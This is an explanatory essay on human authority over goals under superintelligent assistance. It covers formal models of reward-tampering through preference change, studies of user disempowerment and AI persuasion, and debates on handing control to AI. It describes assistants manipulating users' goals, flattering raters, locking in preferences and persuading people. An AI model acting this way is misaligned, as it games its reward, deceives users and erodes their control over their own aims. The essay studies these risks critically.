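# Whether humans should keep control over their own goals under superintelligent assistance

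## What does it mean to control one's own goals, and what would a superintelligent assistant change?

People take advice from AI systems about work, money and health, and many developers expect later systems to advise better than any human could. A superintelligence, in the sense that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard in 2014, is an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. As an assistant, such a system could carry out what a person wants and also affect what the person comes to want. Should people keep the final say over their goals, or leave some of it to the system? This question arises even if the system obeys and gives only true information, so it differs from the more familiar worry about AI systems that escape or defy their operators.

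### The planning case

Suppose a 38-year-old hospital pharmacist asks a very capable assistant to help her plan the next twenty years. She has some savings, a partner who can work anywhere, and a father who is beginning to need help. The assistant finds two plans she could carry out. In one, she stays in her town, cuts her hours and looks after her father. In the other, she retrains abroad for a career in drug research and sees him twice a year.

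The assistant knows her well enough to predict what each way of laying out the plans would do. If it opens with an ordinary week in her father's last years, she will come to want the first life. If it opens with what people of sixty report about the work they never tried, she will come to want the second. Every statement in both versions is true. She would be content in either life, and in either she would say, sincerely, that she had chosen it. Nobody need have designed the assistant to steer her. It has to put something first, and it can foresee what follows from each order. (The case stipulates this power of prediction and does not claim it for any existing system.)

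This can work even if the pharmacist is not gullible. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference gives information about these without being identical to them. On that view, before the conversation begins, the pharmacist already cares about both her father and demanding work. Each version gives one of these values more weight as she forms her plan, without adding a new one.

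### Three things that control can mean

"Control" in this setting can refer to what the AI system does, to a person's circumstances, or to the person's goals.

Engineers and regulators usually take control to mean control over what the AI does. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, draws several aspects of control from the philosophical literature: whether a thing tracks a person's values, wishes or instructions, whether the person understands it and can monitor, change or stop it, and how precisely and how often they can intervene. Control can also be indirect, as when a passenger tells a chauffeur where to go. The pharmacist may have good control in all these respects. She can read a record of what the assistant did, ask it for another draft and switch it off.

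Control over one's circumstances is the power to shape the conditions of one's life. It depends on money, health, law and whether other people stand in the way. The pharmacist has a good deal of this control too, since both plans are open to her. The assistant may have given her more choice by finding a grant that makes the second plan affordable.

Authority over goals means having the final say on what one aims at, including the power to revise it and to refuse advice about it. Formally she has this too, since nothing happens until she agrees. But she would have agreed to the other plan if the assistant had shown her the other page first, so the assistant's choice of which page to open with decided the outcome without her knowledge. She can refuse advice when she recognises it, but the order of two true descriptions does not look like advice.

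Nyholm's first aspect of control, whether the assistant tracks her current values and wishes, shows why the loss would be hard to notice. If the conversation has changed her wishes, the assistant will track the new ones, and her control over it will seem as complete as before.

People can also keep their goals while losing control over their circumstances. A prisoner, for example, may know exactly what he wants to do with his life. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, uses a game against a modern chess engine to illustrate what it is like when a machine's goals prevail over one's own. The human player loses every time but still wants to win. In the planning case, by contrast, the pharmacist's goals change without being defeated.

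### What a superintelligent assistant would add

Authority over one's goals cannot require that they stay fixed or form without other people's influence. Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers all affect what people want, so if influence were enough to destroy this authority, nobody would ever have had it. Tegmark observes that parents have many strategies for passing their goals on to their children, some more successful than others, and that people often change their goals dramatically as they learn and grow wiser.

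A friend who advises the pharmacist also has to mention one plan first, but the friend does not know how the order will affect her choice. She also knows roughly where the friend's sympathies lie, and she can ask someone else who sees it differently. The assistant in the planning case foresees the effect of the order while she does not, and a second assistant may run on the same model. This may be a difference of degree, but it is a large one, because human influence leaves room for accident, rivalry and second thoughts, and accurate prediction removes much of it.

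Superintelligence also makes it harder to check an adviser's reasoning, which is the usual remedy. The pharmacist could ask a human planner for the grounds of a recommendation and take them to another expert. With a system far beyond her understanding, she would mostly have to ask the system to explain itself, and it could foresee how that explanation would affect her too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accepts the general point. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its statement of 30 November 2026, which admits that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

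### Goals, preferences, values and alignment

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, based on what a person currently understands about the options. A value is a standard that a person uses to choose and holds for its own sake. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defends a similar definition, taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor, and notes that writers often treat goals as strategies for pursuing values. Here, a goal is an outcome or way of living that a person or a society aims at. The pharmacist may prefer a morning flight to an evening one. Devotion to her family is among her values. Looking after her father at home for the rest of his life would be a goal. Since one set of values can support several goals, an assistant can change her goal without changing her values.

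Alignment is the work of making an AI system act on intended goals. Tegmark divides it into three problems: making the system learn people's goals, adopt them, and retain them as it becomes more capable. All three start from goals that people already have, and Tegmark sets aside the question of what "our goals" should mean while discussing them. An assistant could therefore solve all three problems and still have helped to form the goals it serves. Goal shaping is any process by which an AI system changes what people want, whether or not anyone intends the change.

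What the assistant is supposed to align with also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. Hardly anyone wants an agent that follows instructions literally. In Tegmark's example, a passenger asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". An agent that follows intentions would avoid this, but a person's intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and in unforeseen situations the person may not have any.

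The assistant might instead infer what people want from their behaviour. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment in both directions between people and AI, lists three objections: people prefer some things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and their preferences adapt, so that someone with few options may learn to want little. Researchers would then have to correct for these problems in the preferences they observe. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that observed preferences are not enough to guide an assistant, and names informed preferences, interests and values as other candidates. An assistant that pursues what it judges good for the person is at the far end of this range of options.

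Each of these moves fixes a real fault but also hands over more of the judgement about what the person should aim for. The pharmacist, the developer or the assistant has to decide which of her preferences count as misinformed. An assistant that pursues her good would pick the opening page that leads to the life it judges better, deliberately choosing her goal. Merely following her instruction to set out the options would not secure her authority over her goal either, because the goal would still depend on the order in which the assistant presented them, and the assistant could have foreseen that order's effect.

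### One person and a whole society

For the pharmacist, the matter is partly private, and she may ignore the assistant or change her mind at fifty. But an assistant that serves much of a population might start conversations the same way with thousands of people in her position, and a profession or a region could then change its aims without any public decision. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also asks whether an assistant should consider only its user's goals and well-being or other people's too. No single user can make that choice for everyone.

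A society can give up control without anyone choosing to. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how this could happen in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay published by OpenAI and adapted from a Harvard lecture, in which he speaks for himself, not the company. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture better than competitors who keep people involved. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its managers have a strong incentive to withdraw. If this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, or more. Every manager may still keep full authority over their personal goals. The reverse is also possible, since voters could keep a working democracy but bring to it goals that their assistants had shaped.

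Permanence makes mistakes more harmful at both levels, because a mistake does more harm the longer it goes uncorrected. The pharmacist can abandon a bad plan, but a society might be unable to do so under permanent management or after value lock-in. Under permanent management, AI systems set the terms of social life and people cannot effectively end the arrangement. After value lock-in, one set of values governs the future and is very unlikely ever to be replaced. Either would also bind people who objected and people not yet born.

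### Late 2026

There is no general agreement that any AI system is superintelligent. Elon Musk declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, and hours later the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Musk was responding to a claim by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of its model Claude. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported on 23 November that the proof was still under scrutiny, and there is no agreed technical threshold by which it could settle the question. It is easier to establish how widely people use assistants, although the figures are OpenAI's own. In early December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and over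 100 million people paid for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* cites an OpenAI executive as saying that users moved into questions about finance and health over the past year. OpenAI's "dots", agents introduced in September, run continuously and act without a prompt. They flag changes in a user's email and calendar, browse websites and, with permission, sign in to accounts, but the user still confirms every payment. An agent that decides which changes to flag already has some influence over what its user thinks about first.

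### Three answers

The first answer is that people should keep authority even where a system would judge better. The pharmacist would use the assistant for facts and errands but choose her own goals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* takes this position for individuals and for humanity as a whole, and gives it as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman, who lead the company, write there that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should lie or who would check it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has likewise rejected a "handover" of society.

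Others would defer to the wiser system. Deference means replacing one's own judgement with another's because one thinks it better, so the pharmacist would ask which life is better for her and take the answer as her goal. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports an argument for deference that unnamed sources attribute to people at Anthropic. On this argument, once AI demonstrably cures diseases and prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical, much as it would be logical to drive less once self-driving cars proved safer. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The comparison with cars also does not justify handing over all control, because the passenger still chooses the destination. A defender of deference can answer that if the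 system's better judgement is a reason to let it choose the route, it is also a reason to let it choose the destination, provided that one can tell who judges destinations better.

People could also hand over some decisions and keep others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Mills reports that he also said people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. When her article appeared, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, interprets his reply as distinguishing machines that govern people from machines that do more of people's work and decision-making. On this view, the pharmacist might let the system check drug doses and manage her pension,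 but keep the choice between her father and the laboratory for herself. This division is difficult when a decision falls on both sides. A pension plan, for example, already assumes some view of how she means to live.

Some people expect a handover of control to AI without wanting one. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who calls rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but sees no other option once superintelligence exists. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator thezvi argues that the alternatives on offer are either worse or unstable, and that not building superintelligent systems is the only plan he knows of that would avoid a handover without being as bad or worse. If he is right, people who want to keep authority over their goals have to make that choice before a superintelligent assistant exists.

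## How can an assistant built to satisfy people's goals end up changing them?

The assistant in the planning case had to put one page first, and nothing in the case determined which, but training could. If a developer scores an assistant by how satisfied its users are, training will reinforce whichever opening page satisfies more of them. A page can satisfy more users by leading them towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

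### Two ways to raise the same score

A person's satisfaction depends on what happens to them and on the standard by which they judge it. An assistant scored on satisfaction can raise its score by improving what happens or, if its behaviour affects the standard, by changing the standard. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on a reward, strengthens any behaviour that scored well, whichever way it raised the score. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that systems which maximise the satisfaction of people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, models the problem formally.

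An assistant that scores each period of a person's life by the goal she holds at the time can score higher by persuading her to want something easier. Suppose the pharmacist has settled on the career in drug research and has ten equal periods ahead of her. This goal is demanding, so even with the assistant's help she rates each period at 5, for a total of 50. If the assistant instead spends the first period persuading her to want an undemanding office job, that period is worth 0 to her. But the assistant can easily meet her new goal, so she rates each of the other nine periods at 8, for a total of 72.

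A period in the office job is worth only 1 by her original goal, so the same life comes to 9. An assistant that scores by that goal will help her with the research career, because 50 is more than 9.

Persuasion also takes time to become the better choice. Over two periods, it yields 8, compared with 10 for leaving her goal alone, and over three it yields 16, compared with 15. An assistant that counts only the next period or two would therefore leave her goal alone in this example.

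### A reward function that can change

Researchers usually model this kind of learning as a Markov decision process, in which a system observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward from a fixed function. Carroll and colleagues let the function change. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process and define it by five components:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as which job the pharmacist holds. A single state is s.
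- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in. A single one, θ, includes everything about the person that affects how they evaluate events: preferences, beliefs, even moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI. A single action is a.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given the present s and θ and the AI's action a.
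- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ assigns to the step from s to s′ under action a. There is one such function for every θ.

Unlike the usual model, this one has a transition function T that lets the AI's action change θ as well as s. When θ changes, the function that evaluates every step also changes, including for steps already taken. In the pharmacist's case, Θ has two members, and persuasion moves her from one to the other.

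The AI follows a policy, π, which is a rule for choosing actions, over H periods. This produces a trajectory, ξ, the full sequence of states, cognitive states and actions. Developers have to choose a function U(ξ) that scores the trajectory, and that choice determines which θ is used to evaluate each period. The choice of θ would not matter if one policy were best under every θ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists.

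In the main example, an AI can either expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates a period without them at 10 and a period with them at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at 100. If we add up the ratings he gives in each of three periods, leaving him alone earns 30, while exposing him every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that maximises this total therefore makes him a conspiracy theorist, even though he initially found the prospect repellent.

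Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where the AI can trigger a predictable and irreversible move from the first to the second. If the long-run average reward after the move is higher than the best average available without it, and the horizon is long enough, then scoring by current goals makes influence the optimal policy. The pharmacist example meets the reward condition, since the average is 8 after the move and at most 5 without it.

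Carroll and colleagues argue that a modeller can't avoid choosing θ by treating the person's cognitive state as part of the world and writing a single reward function over both, because this either amounts to scoring by current goals or leaves open which θ should evaluate each period.

The totals of 72 and 50 predict what a score-maximising assistant would do, but they do not establish that the pharmacist would be better off. A defender of scoring by current goals could argue that persuasion did her good if she is more satisfied at 8 than she would have been at 5, whatever her earlier self thought of office jobs. This assumes that her earlier and later selves use the same scale and that satisfaction adds up over time, and philosophers and economists dispute both. The ratings also depend on how the developer learns what people like, and such methods pick up biases, passing moods and false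 beliefs. Stronger objections from the earlier self would not settle the matter either. If Bob multiplied his objection to conspiracy theories until exposing him to them no longer raised the total score, his later self could multiply its enthusiasm in response, and so on without end.

### Eight scoring rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which standard counts. The table applies them to the pharmacist, assuming that she would have kept her research goal without the assistant, that help with the goal does not itself change it, and that the period of persuasion is worth 0 by either standard.

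| Rule | What evaluates each period | Result for the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The goal she holds in that period | Persuade: 72 against 50 |
| Final reward | The goal she holds at the end, applied to every period | Persuade: 72 against 50 |
| Initial reward | The goal she held at the start | Help: 50 against 9 |
| Natural shifts reward | The goal she would have held in that period without the assistant | Help: 50 against 9 |
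| Constrained real-time reward | Her current goal, but the assistant must leave her goals to develop as they would have without it | Help: the constraint excludes persuasion |
| Myopic reward | Her current goal, with no period after the present one counted | Help: 5 against 0 |
| Privileged reward | One standard that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every standard she could come to hold | No persuasion, if without the assistant she would score above 9 by her original standard |

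Half of the rules reject persuasion outright here, but picking one of them would not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues find that in other cases each rule either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

Real-time reward resembles the way reinforcement learning trains recommender systems, which treat each click as the user's judgement at that moment. Final reward is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight, but it ignores their earlier views completely, which leaves even more room for influence. In Bob's case, it makes manipulation optimal even over a single period. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual training of chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate answers after reading them. A model can then earn a high rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

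Initial reward can push people away from the goals it scores by, even though the system gains nothing from giving them a new standard. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. The AI should motivate him to write, judged by that ambition. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and rates each further period at −10, yet the AI keeps encouraging him because it still scores by his original ambition. Natural shifts reward has the same result because he would have kept the ambition if left alone. It also gives up any improvement in his goals beyond what would have happened anyway.

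Constrained real-time reward prevents influence by definition, but almost any useful action may break the constraint. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under it is to do nothing. The pharmacist gets help under this rule only because of the table's assumption that help doesn't change her goals. Years of study would probably change what she wants, and the constraint would then forbid the assistant from teaching her.

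Myopic reward, which counts only immediate results, removes the incentive for schemes that take time to work, but some influence works immediately. A recommender that looks one step ahead will offer clickbait, which users enjoy briefly, because it does not count the trust they lose later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon would fix the clickbait problem but would also reward the system for converting Bob, so no horizon is safe in general.

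Under privileged reward, someone names the correct standard in advance, such as what the person would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can observe such a standard directly, so whoever specifies it makes the judgement that the other rules were meant to avoid. Even then, the AI may push the person away from the standard, as happens with the poet if the chosen standard is his ambition.

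Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD. It considers only policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (the "UD"), meaning that they do at least as well as an inactive AI by every standard the person could come to hold. From these, it picks one that no other can beat by one standard without doing worse by another. The rule permits influence that every self the person could become would welcome, which might include good teaching. But a policy fails if even one of those selves would prefer inaction, and for Bob only inaction passes. In such cases, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

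There may be no better formula. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once nudged, she has energy, is glad of it, and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has the same states, actions, probabilities and ratings as Bob's, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two alike, even though many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the conspiracy feed. A developer has to add a view from outside the model about which changes in a person's goals are the person's own. A later section discusses the candidates.

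These examples are all tiny and hand-made, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would fail with real users. The paper also assumes that the developer fully knows people's reward functions and has a clear idea of what doing nothing means, which makes the problem look easier than it is. Carroll and colleagues still think AI assistants might manage acceptable compromises, as people routinely do when they help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

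### The cost of holding people to their original goals

Scoring by original goals protected the pharmacist from persuasion, but it also penalizes changes she makes herself. Suppose she pursues drug research with the assistant's help for five periods, then reflects, without any prompting, on what matters to her and decides to go home and look after her father. By her old standard, each period of research is worth 5 and each period at home is worth 2. Her total over ten periods is therefore 5 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 35, compared with 50 if she had never reconsidered. The total would still be 35 even if she now rated her new life at 20 a period, because only her original goals count.

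The rule that forbade the assistant to give her an easier goal therefore also rewards it, by up to 15 points, for keeping her from changing her mind, even when she would have found a better goal. It might fill her calendar, or stop mentioning her father. It could spend two whole periods only distracting her, score 0 in each, and still finish with 25 + 15 = 40 points.

An assistant built to satisfy people's goals can have reason to influence those goals, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in." They describe how it might happen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A player who at first cares only about delivering finished dishes would come to enjoy handling onions with practice. A robot partner that scores by the player's initial tastes has reason to block the onions, even when a delivery would help the team. Each round offers three onions for every plate, so a robot that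 scores by current tastes has reason to block the plates instead and get the player to like onions. Periodically asking people about their goals does not necessarily prevent lock-in. If a user is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and each time it asks, he will confirm that this is what he wants.

An assistant can also slow changes in a person's goals without being rewarded for doing so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which every user has a personal assistant. The assistant updates its estimate of the user's values at rate λ, so the estimate trails the user. Relying on the assistant pulls the user back towards this estimate with strength α, while experience teaches the user, at rate w, which values suit current social conditions. If those conditions change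 at a steady speed v, the equations imply that the user lags behind them by (v/w)(1 + α/λ), leaving aside random variation and differences between users. Without the assistant's pull, the lag is v/w, so a pull three times the updating rate makes the lag four times as large.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment of fixed strength risks locking in values that no longer fit, and that a more adaptive form may be preferable. They also describe "trust traps". In their model, people use an assistant more the better it matches their values, so a user and an assistant who agree can keep relying on each other while both lose touch with the world around them. The link between agreement and trust has some support. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), the 1,000 participants found assistants that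 shared their opinions more trustworthy. The pull towards past values, however, is an assumption of the model. Success in the model is also measured by how well people's values fit prevailing conditions, so a dissenter in an unjust society would count as badly adapted, though Tomašev and colleagues allow that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity.

Faster updating does not solve the pharmacist's problem, though. An assistant that revised its estimate of her goals every day would no longer hold her to an old goal. But if it also maximised her satisfaction, it would score its options by something close to her current goals, and persuasion scored 72 under that rule.

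In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing how preferences change over time, instead of choosing an old or a new goal to satisfy. They argue that changes under an AI's influence should be coherent, have the person's endorsement on reflection, rest on sound knowledge, stay within limits on manipulation, and leave the person more capable. This addresses a gap in the earlier model, which can't directly express that someone minds how their goals change. It would also let the pharmacist go home to her father. But once the assistant had persuaded her, she would sincerely endorse the office job too, so the proposal needs a test that can distinguish the two endorsements.

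Kanwal and Tran also give a reason to doubt that there is an original standard to return to. They review decades of research in which people form preferences partly while stating them. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If preferences form this way, the 5 that the pharmacist gave to a period of research partly reflects how the developer worded the question, and asking it slightly shaped the pharmacist's goals.

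### Does serving people's intentions deplete their agency?

A year before the model of changeable rewards appeared, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argued more broadly in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a superhuman system aligned only to what people intend will wear away their agency, even if it is truthful, understands their values perfectly and seeks no power for itself. By agency they mean the ability to keep choosing among several worthwhile goals and to achieve the ones chosen.

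In their argument, such a system maximises the rating it expects people to give its actions. High ratings are easier to get from people with few, predictable goals, so over many interactions the system will tend to simplify what people want. People would be poor at noticing this. Research on the sense of agency suggests that a person feels in control of an action when its result matches what they expected, and that match does not show where the aim behind the action came from. The pharmacist could therefore feel fully in charge of her move to the office even if the assistant had shaped that goal.

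Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems must protect agency as a separate objective. They propose that the system add a second term to the expected rating. This term sums the value of the goals that everyone affected will still be able to pursue, and applies a penalty for each goal that has lost value. The penalty can be large enough that no economic gain offsets the loss.

A forum post that summarises the paper, also titled *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, calls the loss of agency "guaranteed". One reader objected that people value having good options, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve those options. The reply was that ordinary optimisation would trade this value away for others, and that human values are flexible enough that it could fade. The strength of this reply depends on whether the system scores outcomes by people's current goals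 or their initial ones. A person who has come to want fewer options no longer objects to losing them, if current goals are what count. Scoring by initial goals preserves the weight given to having options, but also locks in those goals.

"Guaranteed" is too strong, because changing a goal raises the system's score only if the new goal scores higher, and sometimes it would not. If the office job had satisfied the pharmacist at 4 a period, persuasion would have scored 36, compared with 50 for helping with her research, so a system scoring by her current goals would have helped with the research.

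The remedy creates another problem for people's authority over their goals. Computing the second term requires deciding which goals promote a person's well-being and how much each is worth. Mitelut and colleagues hold that AI systems must increasingly make these decisions, because people will be unable to foresee the consequences of what such systems do. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a workable first approximation, which would at least let humans determine the list of protected goods. Beyond that list, the system would use its own judgement to decide which of people's options deserve preserving.

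Mitelut and colleagues' evidence comes from small simulations. A simulated person chooses repeatedly among four options with the same average reward: a certain reward of 1, a 25% chance of 4, a 10% chance of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. When the value of each option drifts at random, all four remain in use over 10,000 steps. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates to be most valuable, which raises that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influence. Over time, one option displaces the others. Giving the AI only the person's starting values weakens the effect without stopping it, while a hard limit on how far the AI may shift any value preserves the choices. The person's total reward is higher with the AI's influence, so someone who cared only about satisfaction could count the outcome as a success.

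Such a small nudge can matter because it keeps pushing in the same direction. Random steps mostly cancel out, so after 10,000 steps of size 1, a value has typically moved about 100 from where it began. Over the same period, nudges of 1/200 in one direction add up to 50. This holds only if nothing pulls the value back. Suppose that at every step friends, boredom or experience undo 1% of any departure from the starting value. The nudge then shifts the value by only half a unit, while random influences keep it moving within a range of about seven either way, which makes the AI's effect hard to detect. The simulated person has no such resistance, and the nudge is there because the modellers put it in, not because the AI learned that nudging served its objective. Only observing real users and assistants can show whether users push back and whether assistants push in one direction for long enough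 to matter.

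## What has been measured about AI influence on what people believe, value and do?

Most of the evidence about real users dates from 2026. Some researchers look for signs of influence in large collections of ordinary conversations, which show how people use assistants but rarely what they do afterwards. Others run experiments that compare people who talked to an AI system with people who did not. These experiments can establish that the conversation caused a change, but they usually cover one short conversation on a subject the researchers chose.

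### Signs of influence in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of distortion:

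- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements to Claude. In a severe case, the user does so systematically and may say that they trust only Claude's ethical guidance.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. In a severe case, this covers many decisions in several areas of life.

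If the pharmacist asked Claude whether it would be selfish to leave her father, and accepted the answer as settled, the conversation would count under value judgements. It would count under actions if she had Claude write the message telling him she was leaving and sent it without reading it.

To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard for a four-level scale, because a human might rate some of its severe cases as moderate. The first filter also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed to Opus.

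The table combines the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study with the paper's counts of cases in which the distortion seemed to have happened. Signs included users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. The researchers looked for these signs in both moderate and severe cases.

| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Most common form |
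|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 | Claude agrees with what the user already suspects |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Claude passes judgement on someone's character |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 | Claude writes a complete script for the user |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate and severe cases were concentrated in personal subjects, making up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use, and in education and career. The pharmacist's questions about retraining would therefore fall in a low-risk category and her questions about her father in a high-risk one.

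In most of these conversations, users asked for the answers Claude gave them. They wrote "what should I do" or "am I wrong", and few disputed the answer. Some sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives word for word and later told Claude "it wasn't me". Anthropic describes such users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. The assistant in the previous section persuaded people in order to raise its own score, but an assistant can also end up making someone's value judgements by answering when asked.

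Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. They do not settle on a cause. Users were turning to riskier subjects, but this cannot explain the whole rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the rise was more gradual than a release alone would produce. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Another possibility is that the sample changed. If better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users give feedback to complain about them, and troubling conversations make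 up a larger share of those that remain.

The figures could be too low or too high. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed anyone who later regretted a decision and never told Claude. But a person who delegates a decision may be acting on their own values, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself. The data, the rating models and two of the four authors came from the company that makes Claude. The International Conference on Machine Learning has accepted *Who's in Charge?*, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that others can try them on different assistants. However, outsiders cannot check the ratings against the original conversations.

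### Why did users approve?

In the thumbs-up data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion more favourably than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues offer two interpretations. The finding may show a weakness in training assistants on short-term approval, because people approve of replies that do not serve them in the long run, or it may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

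The researchers tested part of the first reading. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a second AI system that predicts which replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model choose the best from increasingly large batches. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, it should have picked more of them as the batches grew, but the share hardly changed. This preference model therefore did not push Claude away from such replies, nor towards them as strongly as raw user ratings might.

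Approval ratings cannot distinguish someone who knowingly prefers to defer from someone who has been misled and doesn't know it. Users who had apparently taken on false beliefs still gave high ratings. Ratings fell below average where users appeared to have made a value judgement or taken an action that was not their own. (The rated conversations evidently included some such value judgements, although the random sample had none.) These low ratings are weak evidence against a real wish to defer, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret.

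Both readings could be true. If people like handing over decisions, training on their approval will produce assistants that readily accept them. If short-term approval is the problem, developers could ask people again after a few months whether they approve. But if people really want to defer, they might approve just as much then, and somebody would have to argue that deferring was a mistake.

There is some evidence that agreeable replies do harm that users don't notice when they rate them. A 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, looked at real interpersonal conflicts and found that people became less willing to repair a relationship after talking to an AI model that flattered them.

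### How persuasive are AI systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, were instructed to persuade by giving information.

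The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The table gives the figures for the human groups on the same scale.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
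| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the policies, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could look up the response it would have given at any point in their own conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been due to chance.

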